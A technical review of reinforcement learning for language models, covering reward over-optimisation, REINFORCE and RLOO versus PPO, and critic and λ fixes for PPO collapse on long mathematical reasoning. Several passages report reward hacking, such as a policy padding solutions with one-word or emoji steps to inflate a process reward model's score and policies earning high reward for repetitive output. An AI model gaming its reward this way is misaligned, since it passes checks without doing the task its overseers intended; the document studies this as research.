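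As another precaution, an answer received a penalty score of −40 if it contained any token outside the starting model's most likely choices, which together held 95% of the probability. Without either this rule or a KL penalty, accuracy quickly dropped to zero, so the rule probably didn't cause the decline.

The discount factor is harder to dismiss. With γ at 0.93, the final reward counts for 23% of its value 20 tokens before the end, compared with 82% at 0.99. This could make good first steps harder to learn, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise for 2,500 training steps and then fall.

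The learned reward is still the most likely cause, but Zhang and colleagues did not isolate it. Their model was also tiny and wrote very short answers, so we can't infer much from the result about how often a full-sized chat model would fail.

### Mathematics with an added reward model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. Every run rewarded correct final answers. One run used only this true reward, while others added a learned reward.

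Adding an outcome model, which estimates whether a whole solution is correct, changed little. A process model, which scores each step, made the policy less accurate than the true reward alone did. The policy learned to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one padded solution received a total of 146 points.

Each step earned a positive score, so the policy could increase its total without limit by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both made training stable. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add to the total. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so most of the scores cancel in the sum.

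The outcome model was also a learned reward, and it did no harm, at least alongside the true reward, so a learned reward is not harmful in itself. The process model was dangerous because it had an error that the policy could exploit repeatedly, and a hand-written rule that rewarded every step would have the same flaw. No people labelled the steps, so this kind of failure is not specific to human feedback.

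*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) makes a more gradual comparison, using a model's judgement of whether an answer is correct as the reward. In long runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had the true answers for 10% of the training prompts, and fell only slightly when it had them for 1%.

### Code that a program can test

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, report what looks like a more sudden failure. They trained a model with eight billion weights to solve programming problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The team, which first released the work in January 2026, compared three rewards:

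- **Pass or fail.** The model earned 1 if its final program passed every test and 0 otherwise.
- **A reward model.** AceCodeRM-7B, trained on pairs of better and worse programs, scored every attempt.
- **VeRPO.** The team's own method rewarded each attempt for the tests it passed, with more weight on the hard ones, and added a reward for passing them all.

With the reward model, the average share of tests passed collapsed after about 190 steps. The other two runs stayed stable and kept improving.

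More frequent rewards alone don't explain the collapse. The reward model scored every attempt, while the pass-or-fail reward came only at the end. But VeRPO also rewarded every attempt, and a version of it without the final reward also completed training and did well.

The number of attempts did matter. With only one attempt per problem, the run with the reward model finished normally, and its average score was about 0.9 points below that of the pass-or-fail run. Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on programs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Repeated attempts may have produced more such programs, but the team did not test this.

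### Over-optimisation without a policy gradient

Best-of-n doesn't change a model's weights, yet it over-optimised Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, just as PPO did. The two methods gave similar quality at the same reward-model score, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with human labelers. PPO's gold score peaked slightly higher.

Direct preference methods over-optimise too. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, with no critic, no clipping and no new samples from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL divergence, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

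The 2022 PPO formula fits these win rates well, but so does a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The good fit is therefore not evidence that DPO and PPO fail by the same mechanism.

Comparisons don't determine how much probability DPO gives to answers that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and two people compare the first two and disagree about which is better. DPO's loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of these two answers by the same factor. If they started out equally likely, the loss is the same for a policy that gives each of them 50% and for one that puts almost all its probability on the third answer and splits the rest equally between the first two. With real text, almost all possible answers are unjudged, like the third one.

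Models with one billion weights began to over-optimise almost immediately, while those with 6.9 billion were less prone to it. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, but in DPO the policy itself serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found similar declines when DPO used fresh samples. Their policies wrote pairs of stories, a judge model chose the better story in each pair, and a gold model with 32 billion weights rated the results. By the end of training, policies had lost an average of 60 Elo points from their peak when the judge answered directly, and 130 when it reasoned before answering.

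The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

With one of the reasoning judges, a policy with eight billion weights peaked at about step 130, while one with four billion peaked at about step 320. Larger policies may exploit a reward model sooner after all. But Raychev and colleagues counted training steps rather than KL divergence, so the larger policy may just have moved away from its starting point faster.

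They also found that a gold model can give high ratings to repetitive writing. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. This repetition is close to the pattern collapse that the Fudan team saw.

Over-optimisation therefore doesn't depend on policy gradients, so replacing PPO doesn't remove it. The choice of method does affect how far the model moves from its starting point and how soon quality peaks.

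### Does a learned reward also cause training collapse?

These comparisons provide much less evidence about training collapse. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the proxy score kept growing roughly in line with d after the gold score had started to fall. An imperfect reward model and the lack of a penalty were therefore not enough to make the proxy score crash.

The collapse that Lin and colleagues saw with a weak KL penalty must have had some further cause. They used a different model, different code, and a different learning rate and batch size, any of which could have mattered.

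The coding run is the best candidate for a collapse caused by a learned reward, but the evidence is ambiguous because Wang and colleagues plot the share of tests passed rather than the AceCodeRM score, which the model was trained to maximise. If that score kept rising, the run was a severe case of over-optimisation, but if it fell as well, the run was a training collapse.

The stability of the runs with true rewards doesn't settle whether learned rewards cause the instability either. Reasoning models can collapse even when a program checks their answers, especially when they write thousands of tokens. The puzzle solutions were only about 20 characters long, and λ was 1, so the advantages carried the final reward back to earlier tokens without relying on the critic. A learned reward might also contribute to instability indirectly, for instance if inflated scores make the critic less accurate,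 as Fu and colleagues suspect.

Looking for such effects in the puzzle would take little compute. A model with 124 million weights is small enough to train many times with each reward, using identical settings, and to record both the learned and the true reward in every run. Repeating the runs with longer solutions and a lower λ would make training depend more on the critic and test whether the learned reward then makes collapse more likely.

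## Cohere's removal of PPO's parts

While Fudan's group looked for settings that would keep PPO stable, researchers at the AI company Cohere questioned whether RLHF needed PPO's safeguards at all. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed PPO's parts one by one and found that a plain policy gradient produced better answers than full PPO.

### Why RLHF might be easier than games

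PPO's critic reduces noise in the gradient but adds some bias, and clipping limits the damage from updates on stale samples. Both are useful when a policy starts from random weights and changes quickly. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF is an easier setting, because its policy starts as a capable model that already favours a few sensible next tokens. Earlier researchers often found REINFORCE too noisy for generating text, but their models started from random or weak initial weights.

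The team measured how narrow the choice of next token is in a fine-tuned Llama-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16.

A short calculation shows how much this helps. Take the gradient for one sampled token a with respect to the raw scores that the network gives all tokens. It equals the advantage times a vector with 1 − p_a in the position of a and −p_i in every other position i. The average squared length of that vector is

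1 − Σ p_i²

This is almost exactly 1 when 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and 0 when the model is certain. With an average of 60% on the top token, it is at most 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. So concentrated probability removes at least a third of this source of noise, which helps but is hardly enough to make a hard problem easy. The quality of the first samples probably matters too, since a pretrained model's answers get informative scores from the start.

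Ahmadian and colleagues also question whether the critic is useful. The reward model scores only complete answers, and adding a token has no uncertain consequences, unlike a move in a game against an opponent. They therefore treat the whole answer as one action, so REINFORCE needs a baseline for each answer but no predictions for partial answers.

### Lowering λ and switching off clipping

The team first varied λ in PPO runs with Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

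A lower λ makes the advantages rest more on the critic's predictions, so the result supports the claim that the critic's bias does more harm than noise here. The size of the harm depends on the critic, though, and a more accurate one might have narrowed the gap. (Work on much longer mathematical answers reached the opposite conclusion about λ.)

Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every model and dataset. Cohere's researchers took two gradient steps on each batch. The probability ratios that PPO clips are all 1 at the first step, so clipping has no effect there, and it affected less than 10% of the loss on average at the second.

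Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference to the reward. Also removing the probability ratio, with λ set to 1, if anything raised the reward slightly. This leaves an ordinary policy gradient that uses the critic only as a baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues call "vanilla policy gradient". In earlier tests on simulated robots, PPO's objective had beaten the plain policy gradient on all five tasks, but those runs made many more updates on each batch.

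### The leave-one-out baseline

Without a critic, REINFORCE needs another baseline. The simplest is a running average of all past rewards, but this ignores the prompt, so even a good answer to a difficult prompt may fall below it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which other researchers had proposed in 2019, samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (1 / (k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

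R_i is the reward model's score for answer i minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. The policy samples the other answers independently of answer i, so their average reward acts as a constant in the update for answer i, and subtracting it from R_i doesn't change the expected gradient.

If R̄ is the average of all k rewards, the other rewards add up to kR̄ − R_i, and the formula becomes

A_i = (k / (k − 1)) (R_i − R̄)

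With four answers, RLOO's advantages are thus 4/3 times the distance from the group average. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which introduced a public version of RLOO, includes an example with rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8:

| Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 3.67 | +1.33 |
| 8 | 2.67 | +5.33 |

RLOO lowers the probability of the first two answers and raises that of the last two. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, so RLOO avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues identified in PPO, where a shift in a prompt's scores changes the update. GRPO also compares answers within a group, but it then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters for clipping.

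Hugging Face also found signs that rounding error can inflate figures on clipping. Its RLOO code computes one probability ratio for the whole answer and clips it as PPO would. Clipping discarded 20% to 40% of the data, compared with about 3% in PPO, and taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed that share. The team therefore blames 16-bit rounding, which gives a token slightly different probabilities during sampling and training.

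In their example, the rounding errors had a spread of about 5% per token. If the errors are independent, their combined spread grows to about 35% over 50 tokens (5% times the square root of 50), well past a clipping limit of 20%. Rounding may also have caused some of the clipping that Cohere measured, in which case the policy was changing even less than Cohere's 5% figure suggests.

### The win rates

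Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference summaries or the answers that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of wins:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
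| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The paper reports that vanilla policy gradient, a form of REINFORCE, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, although the smallest gap in its table is 2.8. RLOO did even better, partly because it learned from several answers to each prompt.

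The team also added random noise to the reward model's scores. The noise lowered RLOO's reward, but much less than it lowered the reward of RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on the best of several answers. So a noisy reward doesn't necessarily ruin a policy-gradient run. But the test did not include PPO, and random noise is less dangerous than an error the policy can learn to exploit.

### A better win rate is not a lower failure rate

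These results show that PPO's extra parts did not improve the answers, but they are much weaker evidence about stability. The team reported each method's win rate at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, so a run that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. The table also has only one result per method and setting, with no spread over random seeds.

The team did not study over-optimisation either, and removing the critic or clipping does not protect against a flawed reward model. In a later comparison of many algorithms by Google researchers, some models earned high rewards for repetitive output, including one that kept repeating the fragment "increa".

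The largest gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, 20.3 points, also comes from a suspicious run. PPO's answers with Llama-7B averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, which put very short answers at a disadvantage.

A critic that underestimates scores could explain this, because it encourages the policy to stop early when λ is below 1. Ahmadian and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so it is unclear whether the gap reflects a weakness of PPO or of this particular critic.

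### How good was Cohere's PPO?

The team tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and there is some evidence that a better PPO would have done about as well. Hugging Face repeated the summary experiment with the starting models and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released. Its RLOO model with 6.9 billion weights won 78.7% of comparisons, slightly more than Cohere's best, but Hugging Face describes this as only "competitive" with its own carefully built PPO. RLOO had clearer practical advantages, using 50% to 70% less memory than PPO and running two to three times as fast.

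A much larger search favours Cohere's conclusion. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms at Google in more than 3,500 runs. They considered Cohere's search of settings somewhat limited, so they gave each algorithm the same computing budget. For PPO they tried three learning rates, three strengths of KL penalty and three sampling temperatures. The table gives win rates, as scored by a reward model with two billion weights, against the fine-tuned Gemma model of the same size that every run had started from:

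| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% |

With 200 prompts per comparison, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about five points. The 12-point gap between PPO and REINFORCE with a baseline on summaries is therefore probably real. The 7-point gap on dialogue could be chance, though it was 10 points with a larger reward model. GRPO did well despite keeping PPO's clipping, which suggests that the critic hurt PPO more than the clipping did. But Spangher and colleagues did not vary λ or the batch size, and both can greatly affect PPO's performance.

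*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows the effect of batch size and other settings most clearly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the fine-tuned starting model scored 38.6%, and basic PPO lowered the score to 18.0%. Adding normalised advantages, a large batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised it to 44.4%. With this moving reference, the KL penalty depends more on recent changes to the policy than on its total distance from the starting model. Tuned PPO also reached 22.4% on CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems.

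On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. PPO was far more sensitive to its settings on programs, which tests can check, than on human preferences. This is hard to explain if learned rewards are the main source of PPO's sensitivity. It also means that poor tuning could have lowered the score of Cohere's PPO only slightly on dialogue. But the tasks differ in other ways, such as their difficulty and the kind of answer they require.

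### When the ratio and clipping matter

Cohere's runs used recent samples, with two gradient steps per batch, and the answers were short. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the samples were sometimes much older. Repeated use of the same samples hurt PPO less than REINFORCE. In one test, where the reward favoured short answers, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one. The team attributes this to PPO's correction for old samples, which stops the most outdated ones from contributing to the gradient.

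This robustness had limits. When Tajwar and colleagues collected larger batches and used each sample only once, later updates relied on staler samples and PPO learned more slowly.

The most detailed test of the ratio dates from 2026. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, start from the gradient for a single token:

(0 if clipped, otherwise 1) · A_t · ρ_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

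The ratio ρ_t here weights each sample to correct for its having come from an older policy, and it also determines whether clipping sets the gradient to zero. The team removed these two functions separately while using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, with an exact reward, no KL penalty and two updates per batch.

Removing the weight had almost no effect on stability in GRPO or three of its variants. Removing clipping from GRPO made training clearly unstable, which seems to contradict Cohere's result.

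The explanation may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, and the rest earn 0. The correct answer is 0.875 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 raises this to an advantage of about 2.6. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, remained stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test. Its final reward was 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping. RLOO and Cohere's version of REINFORCE don't divide either, so their updates may also have been small enough not to need clipping.

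Fresh samples alone did not keep GRPO stable. With one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect, GRPO improved for a while before its reward collapsed and the policy moved far from the reference model. A small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) did not prevent this, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Yet GRPO remained stable with 8 and 16 updates per batch, in runs of 400 and 800 steps. Clipping may have kept these runs stable, since it can take effect once the ratios have moved away from 1.

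Zhang, Kim and colleagues also tried an objective modelled on GPG, a published method with neither a ratio nor clipping. Training collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but adding a strong enough KL penalty made it stable. They cite two methods designed for much older samples, TBA and OAPL, that also drop the ratio and rely on a KL penalty. On this evidence, training needs some limit on how far the policy moves, and clipping is one way to provide it.

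Cohere never removed its own limit of this kind, a KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. Coefficients depend on the scale of the reward, so those from the two studies are not directly comparable. Cohere's runs were also short, from about 100 steps with Llama to 600 on summaries. The penalty and the short runs may explain why clipping seemed unnecessary. A longer run of Cohere's policy gradient without the penalty would have tested this.

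The 2026 results also complicate Cohere's argument that concentrated probability makes training easy. Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that changing the probability p of one outcome by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The same small change in probability therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The raw gradient is small for a token to which the model already assigns a high probability, but the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so the probability can still change.

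To test whether confident answers were the problem, the team skipped every answer whose geometric mean token probability was above 0.86. Training then stayed stable with one update per batch, whereas skipping the same share of answers at random led to a collapse within 100 steps. A confident starting model may therefore make the gradient less noisy early on but destabilize training later, as training makes it more confident.

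These collapses happened with an exact reward and no critic, so neither a reward model nor a critic can have caused them. The setting was quite different from Cohere's, since the models had only 1.5 to 3 billion weights and solved puzzles and mathematics problems instead of holding conversations. The team also used one program for sampling and another for training, and a small mismatch between the two may have contributed to the collapses.

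## PPO on long mathematical reasoning with checked answers

PPO can also collapse when it keeps its critic and a program computes the reward. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, ran into this at ByteDance while training a model to solve hard mathematics problems. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.)

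The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a few dozen examples to teach it to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. During PPO, a program checked only the answer and returned 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The team set the KL penalty to zero because they thought a rule was much harder to exploit than a reward model. They kept two common RLHF settings by using a λ of 0.95 and starting the critic from the weights of a reward model, though that reward model didn't score any answers in these runs.

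Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. Plain PPO ended at 5.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The team plotted test accuracy rather than the training reward, but both depend on the same check of the answers, so this was almost certainly a training collapse and not over-optimisation.

### A critic that undervalues unfinished answers

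A reward model gives a meaningful score only at the last token, as Huang and colleagues showed with their summariser. Its outputs at earlier tokens tend to be low because the answer is unfinished. But a critic needs to make good predictions at every token.

A critic that starts from a reward model therefore makes predictions that rise as the answer goes on. Since the only reward comes at the end, the prediction error at every earlier token is just the rise from one prediction to the next:

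δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) > 0

GAE adds up these errors over the tokens that follow, so earlier tokens accumulate more of them. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages and found that they were more inflated for earlier tokens. They conclude that this inflation made the model prefer short answers.

That conclusion is incomplete, because inflated advantages alone would not shorten the outputs. Adding the same amount to the advantage of every possible next token does not change the average gradient. The harm comes from inflating the advantages of some tokens more than others.

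Suppose the model can either finish now or reason for another 1,000 tokens, and would earn 0 on average either way. An accurate critic would predict 0. This one predicts −1, and its prediction rises by 0.001 per token until it reaches 0 at the end. The average advantages are then:

| Next step | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now | +1 | +1 |
| Keep reasoning | +0.02 | +1 |

Finishing brings the reward immediately, so its advantage is 0 − (−1) = 1. If the model keeps reasoning, the reward is too far away to have much effect at λ = 0.95, and the advantage is only the sum of the next few dozen small rises in the value estimate, 0.001 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.02. PPO then pushes the model strongly towards finishing. Even if finishing early lowered the expected reward to −0.5, its advantage would still be +0.5, so PPO can shorten answers while accuracy falls.

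At λ = 1 the two choices have equal advantages, because both are the final reward minus the same wrong prediction. So the badly initialised critic does this damage only when λ is below 1.

### How the final reward fades

The second cause that Yuan and colleagues identify affects how the critic learns. PPO trains the critic towards a target, which is its current prediction plus the GAE advantage. With a single reward R at the end, k tokens after token t, the target works out as

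(1 − λ) [ V(s_{t+1}) + λ V(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(k−1) V(s_{t+k}) ] + λ^k R

So the reward fades in the critic's target as it does in the advantages. After 100 tokens, its weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, treats that weight as zero in practice. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own predictions, with half of the weight on those for the next 14 tokens.

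The critic therefore learns about the early part of an answer mostly from its own predictions for slightly later parts. Errors in those predictions pass back to earlier positions, and the training targets shift whenever the critic changes. Information about the real outcome has to spread back from the end of the answer over many rounds of training. This can be faster with a neural network than with a table that has a separate entry for each position, because the network generalises between similar positions, but it can still be slow when an answer is several thousand tokens long.

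When λ = 1, the bracketed term disappears and the target is R at every token, so training the critic becomes ordinary regression on the actual outcomes.

### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their corrected method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before PPO begins, they hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the outcomes with λ = 1. During this pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly as its predictions moved into the right range, then more slowly. The team interprets the slower phase as the critic learning which tokens help.

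After 100 steps of PPO, the model's AIME accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150. The team suspects that the critic overfitted when pretrained for 150 steps. With a pretrained critic, answers no longer shrank at the start of PPO.

The other repair uses a different λ for each network. The critic learns with λ = 1, so the reward reaches every token at full strength, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that this adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever critic is used. But their derivation shows only that the prediction subtracted at token t contributes zero to the gradient on average. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later tokens, so an inaccurate critic still biases the gradient.

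They tested the repairs with a context of 8,000 tokens. Besides AIME, the table covers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and programming problems from the contest site Codeforces:

| Method | AIME, accuracy | GPQA | Codeforces | AIME, solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.8 | – | – | 63.0 |
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| VC-PPO without separate λs | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 | 66.7 |
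| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 | 76.6 |

At equal context length, the repairs raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from a run with a 16,000-token context. The results table lists that run at 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO at the same context length. The paper reports no score for plain PPO at 16,000 tokens.

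The third row is also easy to misread. "Without separate λs" might suggest that both were at the usual 0.95. But the team also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME, accuracy | GPQA | Codeforces | AIME, solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 | 73.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 | 76.7 |
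| 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 | 66.7 |

The last row matches the run "without separate λs" on both AIME measures and on GPQA, and differs only on Codeforces. That run therefore seems to have had both λs set to 1. The full VC-PPO result also seems to come from a policy λ of 0.99.

If so, the 12.5-point gap on AIME measures the benefit of lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.99. The argument about fading rewards was that a critic trained with λ = 0.95 would fail, and the gap doesn't test that. The table also has no run without critic pretraining. The test has only 30 problems, and each setting has one score, with no spread over random seeds.

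### VAPO fills some of the gaps

The follow-up started from the same model without any fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues kept both repairs and added five further changes, then removed each of the seven in turn. These are the AIME scores that bear on the critic and λ:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without adapting λ to answer length | 45 |
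| VAPO | 60 |

Critic pretraining was essential in this set-up, which also had a policy λ below 1. Without pretraining, the model collapsed as it did with plain PPO, and gave answers with hardly any reasoning.

Without separate λs, the score fell by 27 points, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the reward fading as it is passed back through the answer. Their explanation implies that the critic's λ was below 1 in that run, which would make it the comparison missing from the earlier paper. Each of the other four changes, such as a looser upper limit on the probability ratio and several answers per prompt, accounted for 5 to 14 points. The full method reached 60 or 61 in three runs, and none of them crashed.

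### Plain PPO with λ at 1

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept training stable without either repair. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, without prior fine-tuning, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and both λ and γ were 1.

Accuracy and answer length rose together, and the largest model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024. When the team set λ to 0.95, the reward rose more slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became erratic.

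The critic started from the base language model with a randomly initialised output layer, so its first predictions must have been poor. Yet training was stable without critic pretraining. This fits the example above, in which a wrong prediction favours finishing early only if λ is below 1. The random output layer also avoids the bias of a reward model, whose outputs rise towards the end of an answer. A run that started the critic from a reward model, skipped critic pretraining and set λ to 1 would show whether the initialisation or λ matters more.

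"Plain PPO" is a slightly misleading name for this set-up. The team made one policy update on each batch of samples, so clipping had no effect, and with λ at 1 the critic served only as a baseline. The resulting method is close to the "vanilla policy gradient" of Cohere's researchers, who worked with short answers and also got the highest reward with λ at 1.

DeepSeek reported the same sensitivity in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, and nearly as well with λ at 1. The model tested had 16 billion weights and used 2.4 billion of them for each token. According to the paper, a critic is harder to train for reasoning than for chat because a model that reconsiders its work may later discard what it first wrote, so an unfinished answer gives little indication of the final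 reward.

Other groups also made PPO work, though most projects used different algorithms. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 projects that trained reasoning models on checked answers. Three used standard PPO, two used ByteDance's modified versions, and five used standard GRPO.

### Is a policy λ of 1 too noisy?

The two teams seem to disagree about λ. Hu and colleagues got the most stable training and the best results with λ = 1, while Yuan and colleagues found that a policy λ of 1 did worse than every lower value they tried.

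The results disagree partly because the experiments compared different λ settings. Hu and colleagues don't mention separate λs, so their run at 0.95 probably used that value for both the critic and the policy. In the other experiment, the critic's λ was always 1. Together, the results suggest that 0.95 for both is worst, 1 for both is better, and 1 for the critic with a slightly lower value for the policy can be better still.

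Noise in each update may also matter. At λ = 1, every token in a wrong answer tends to get a low advantage, even those in useful steps, and only averaging over many answers corrects this. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 answers for every policy update (64 for each of 128 prompts). The PPO baseline in the VAPO experiments also sampled 8,192 answers at a time, but split them into 16 updates of 512. With a sixteenth of the answers, the random error in each update is about four times as large. If Yuan and colleagues used similar batches, they had more to gain from a lower λ.

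Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object to λ = 1 for other reasons in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They derive a bound on the average PPO loss in which the critic's errors grow in proportion to answer length at λ = 1, but stay constant when λ is below 1. They also report slow or unstable training at λ = 1.

The bound is for the worst case, in which the critic's predictions keep drifting in one direction from token to token. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the error in an advantage is the error in V(s_t). If rewards and the critic's predictions stay between −1 and 1, this error cannot exceed 2, however long the answer is. The experiments used very small training sets, some with only four problems, so they are weak evidence about large runs.

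They also trained a small model on four problems that it never solved, and its answers got longer. They argue that, with λ below 1, repeated failure favours longer answers and success favours shorter ones. Most of the ByteDance model's early answers to hard problems were presumably wrong too, yet they got shorter. Having λ below 1 would not explain that on its own, which again points to the critic's starting weights.

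Yue and colleagues found that no single value of λ suits all answers, since 0.95 spans most of a short answer but only a tiny part of a long one. They set the policy's λ according to the answer's length in tokens, l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α l)

With the paper's α of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Even with λ this close to 1, λ^l is roughly e^(−1/α), or e^(−20), so the final reward still has practically no direct influence on the first token. The critic has to supply nearly all of the information for that token.

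Two teams in 2026 used the same formula with α = 1.5. At this value, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−0.67), or 0.51, regardless of the response's length. This is much closer to Open-Reasoner-Zero's setting than to VAPO's.

### Critics in 2026

One of those teams, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), describes its method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The method trains the critic with λ = 1 and updates it twice for each policy update. It helped to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights, so critics can work at very large scale. But a well-trained critic evidently doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. In the team's experiments with a 30-billion-weight model, unmodified VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps when sampling and training ran at the same time and samples were out of date.

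Most large projects have nonetheless stopped using critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty and cost of training an accurate one. Other work from 2026 shows that critics still give only rough value estimates, even with the 2025 fixes.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, paused a model at various points in its answers, sampled many continuations from each point, and counted how many were correct. The chance of success often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved. Sometimes the predictions moved in the wrong direction, a problem that *TPPO* (2026) also documents.

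λ was already 1 in these runs. Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss that trains the critic. For an answer of T tokens with reward R, predictions v_t and an average prediction v̄,

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through a correct answer. Predicting those two values exactly gives a loss of 0.34, whereas predicting 0.5 throughout gives 0.25.

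Over enough answers, training still favors accurate predictions, because many other answers reach the first point and then fail. But two long answers to the same problem rarely share more than their opening words, so the critic is trained on few such direct comparisons.

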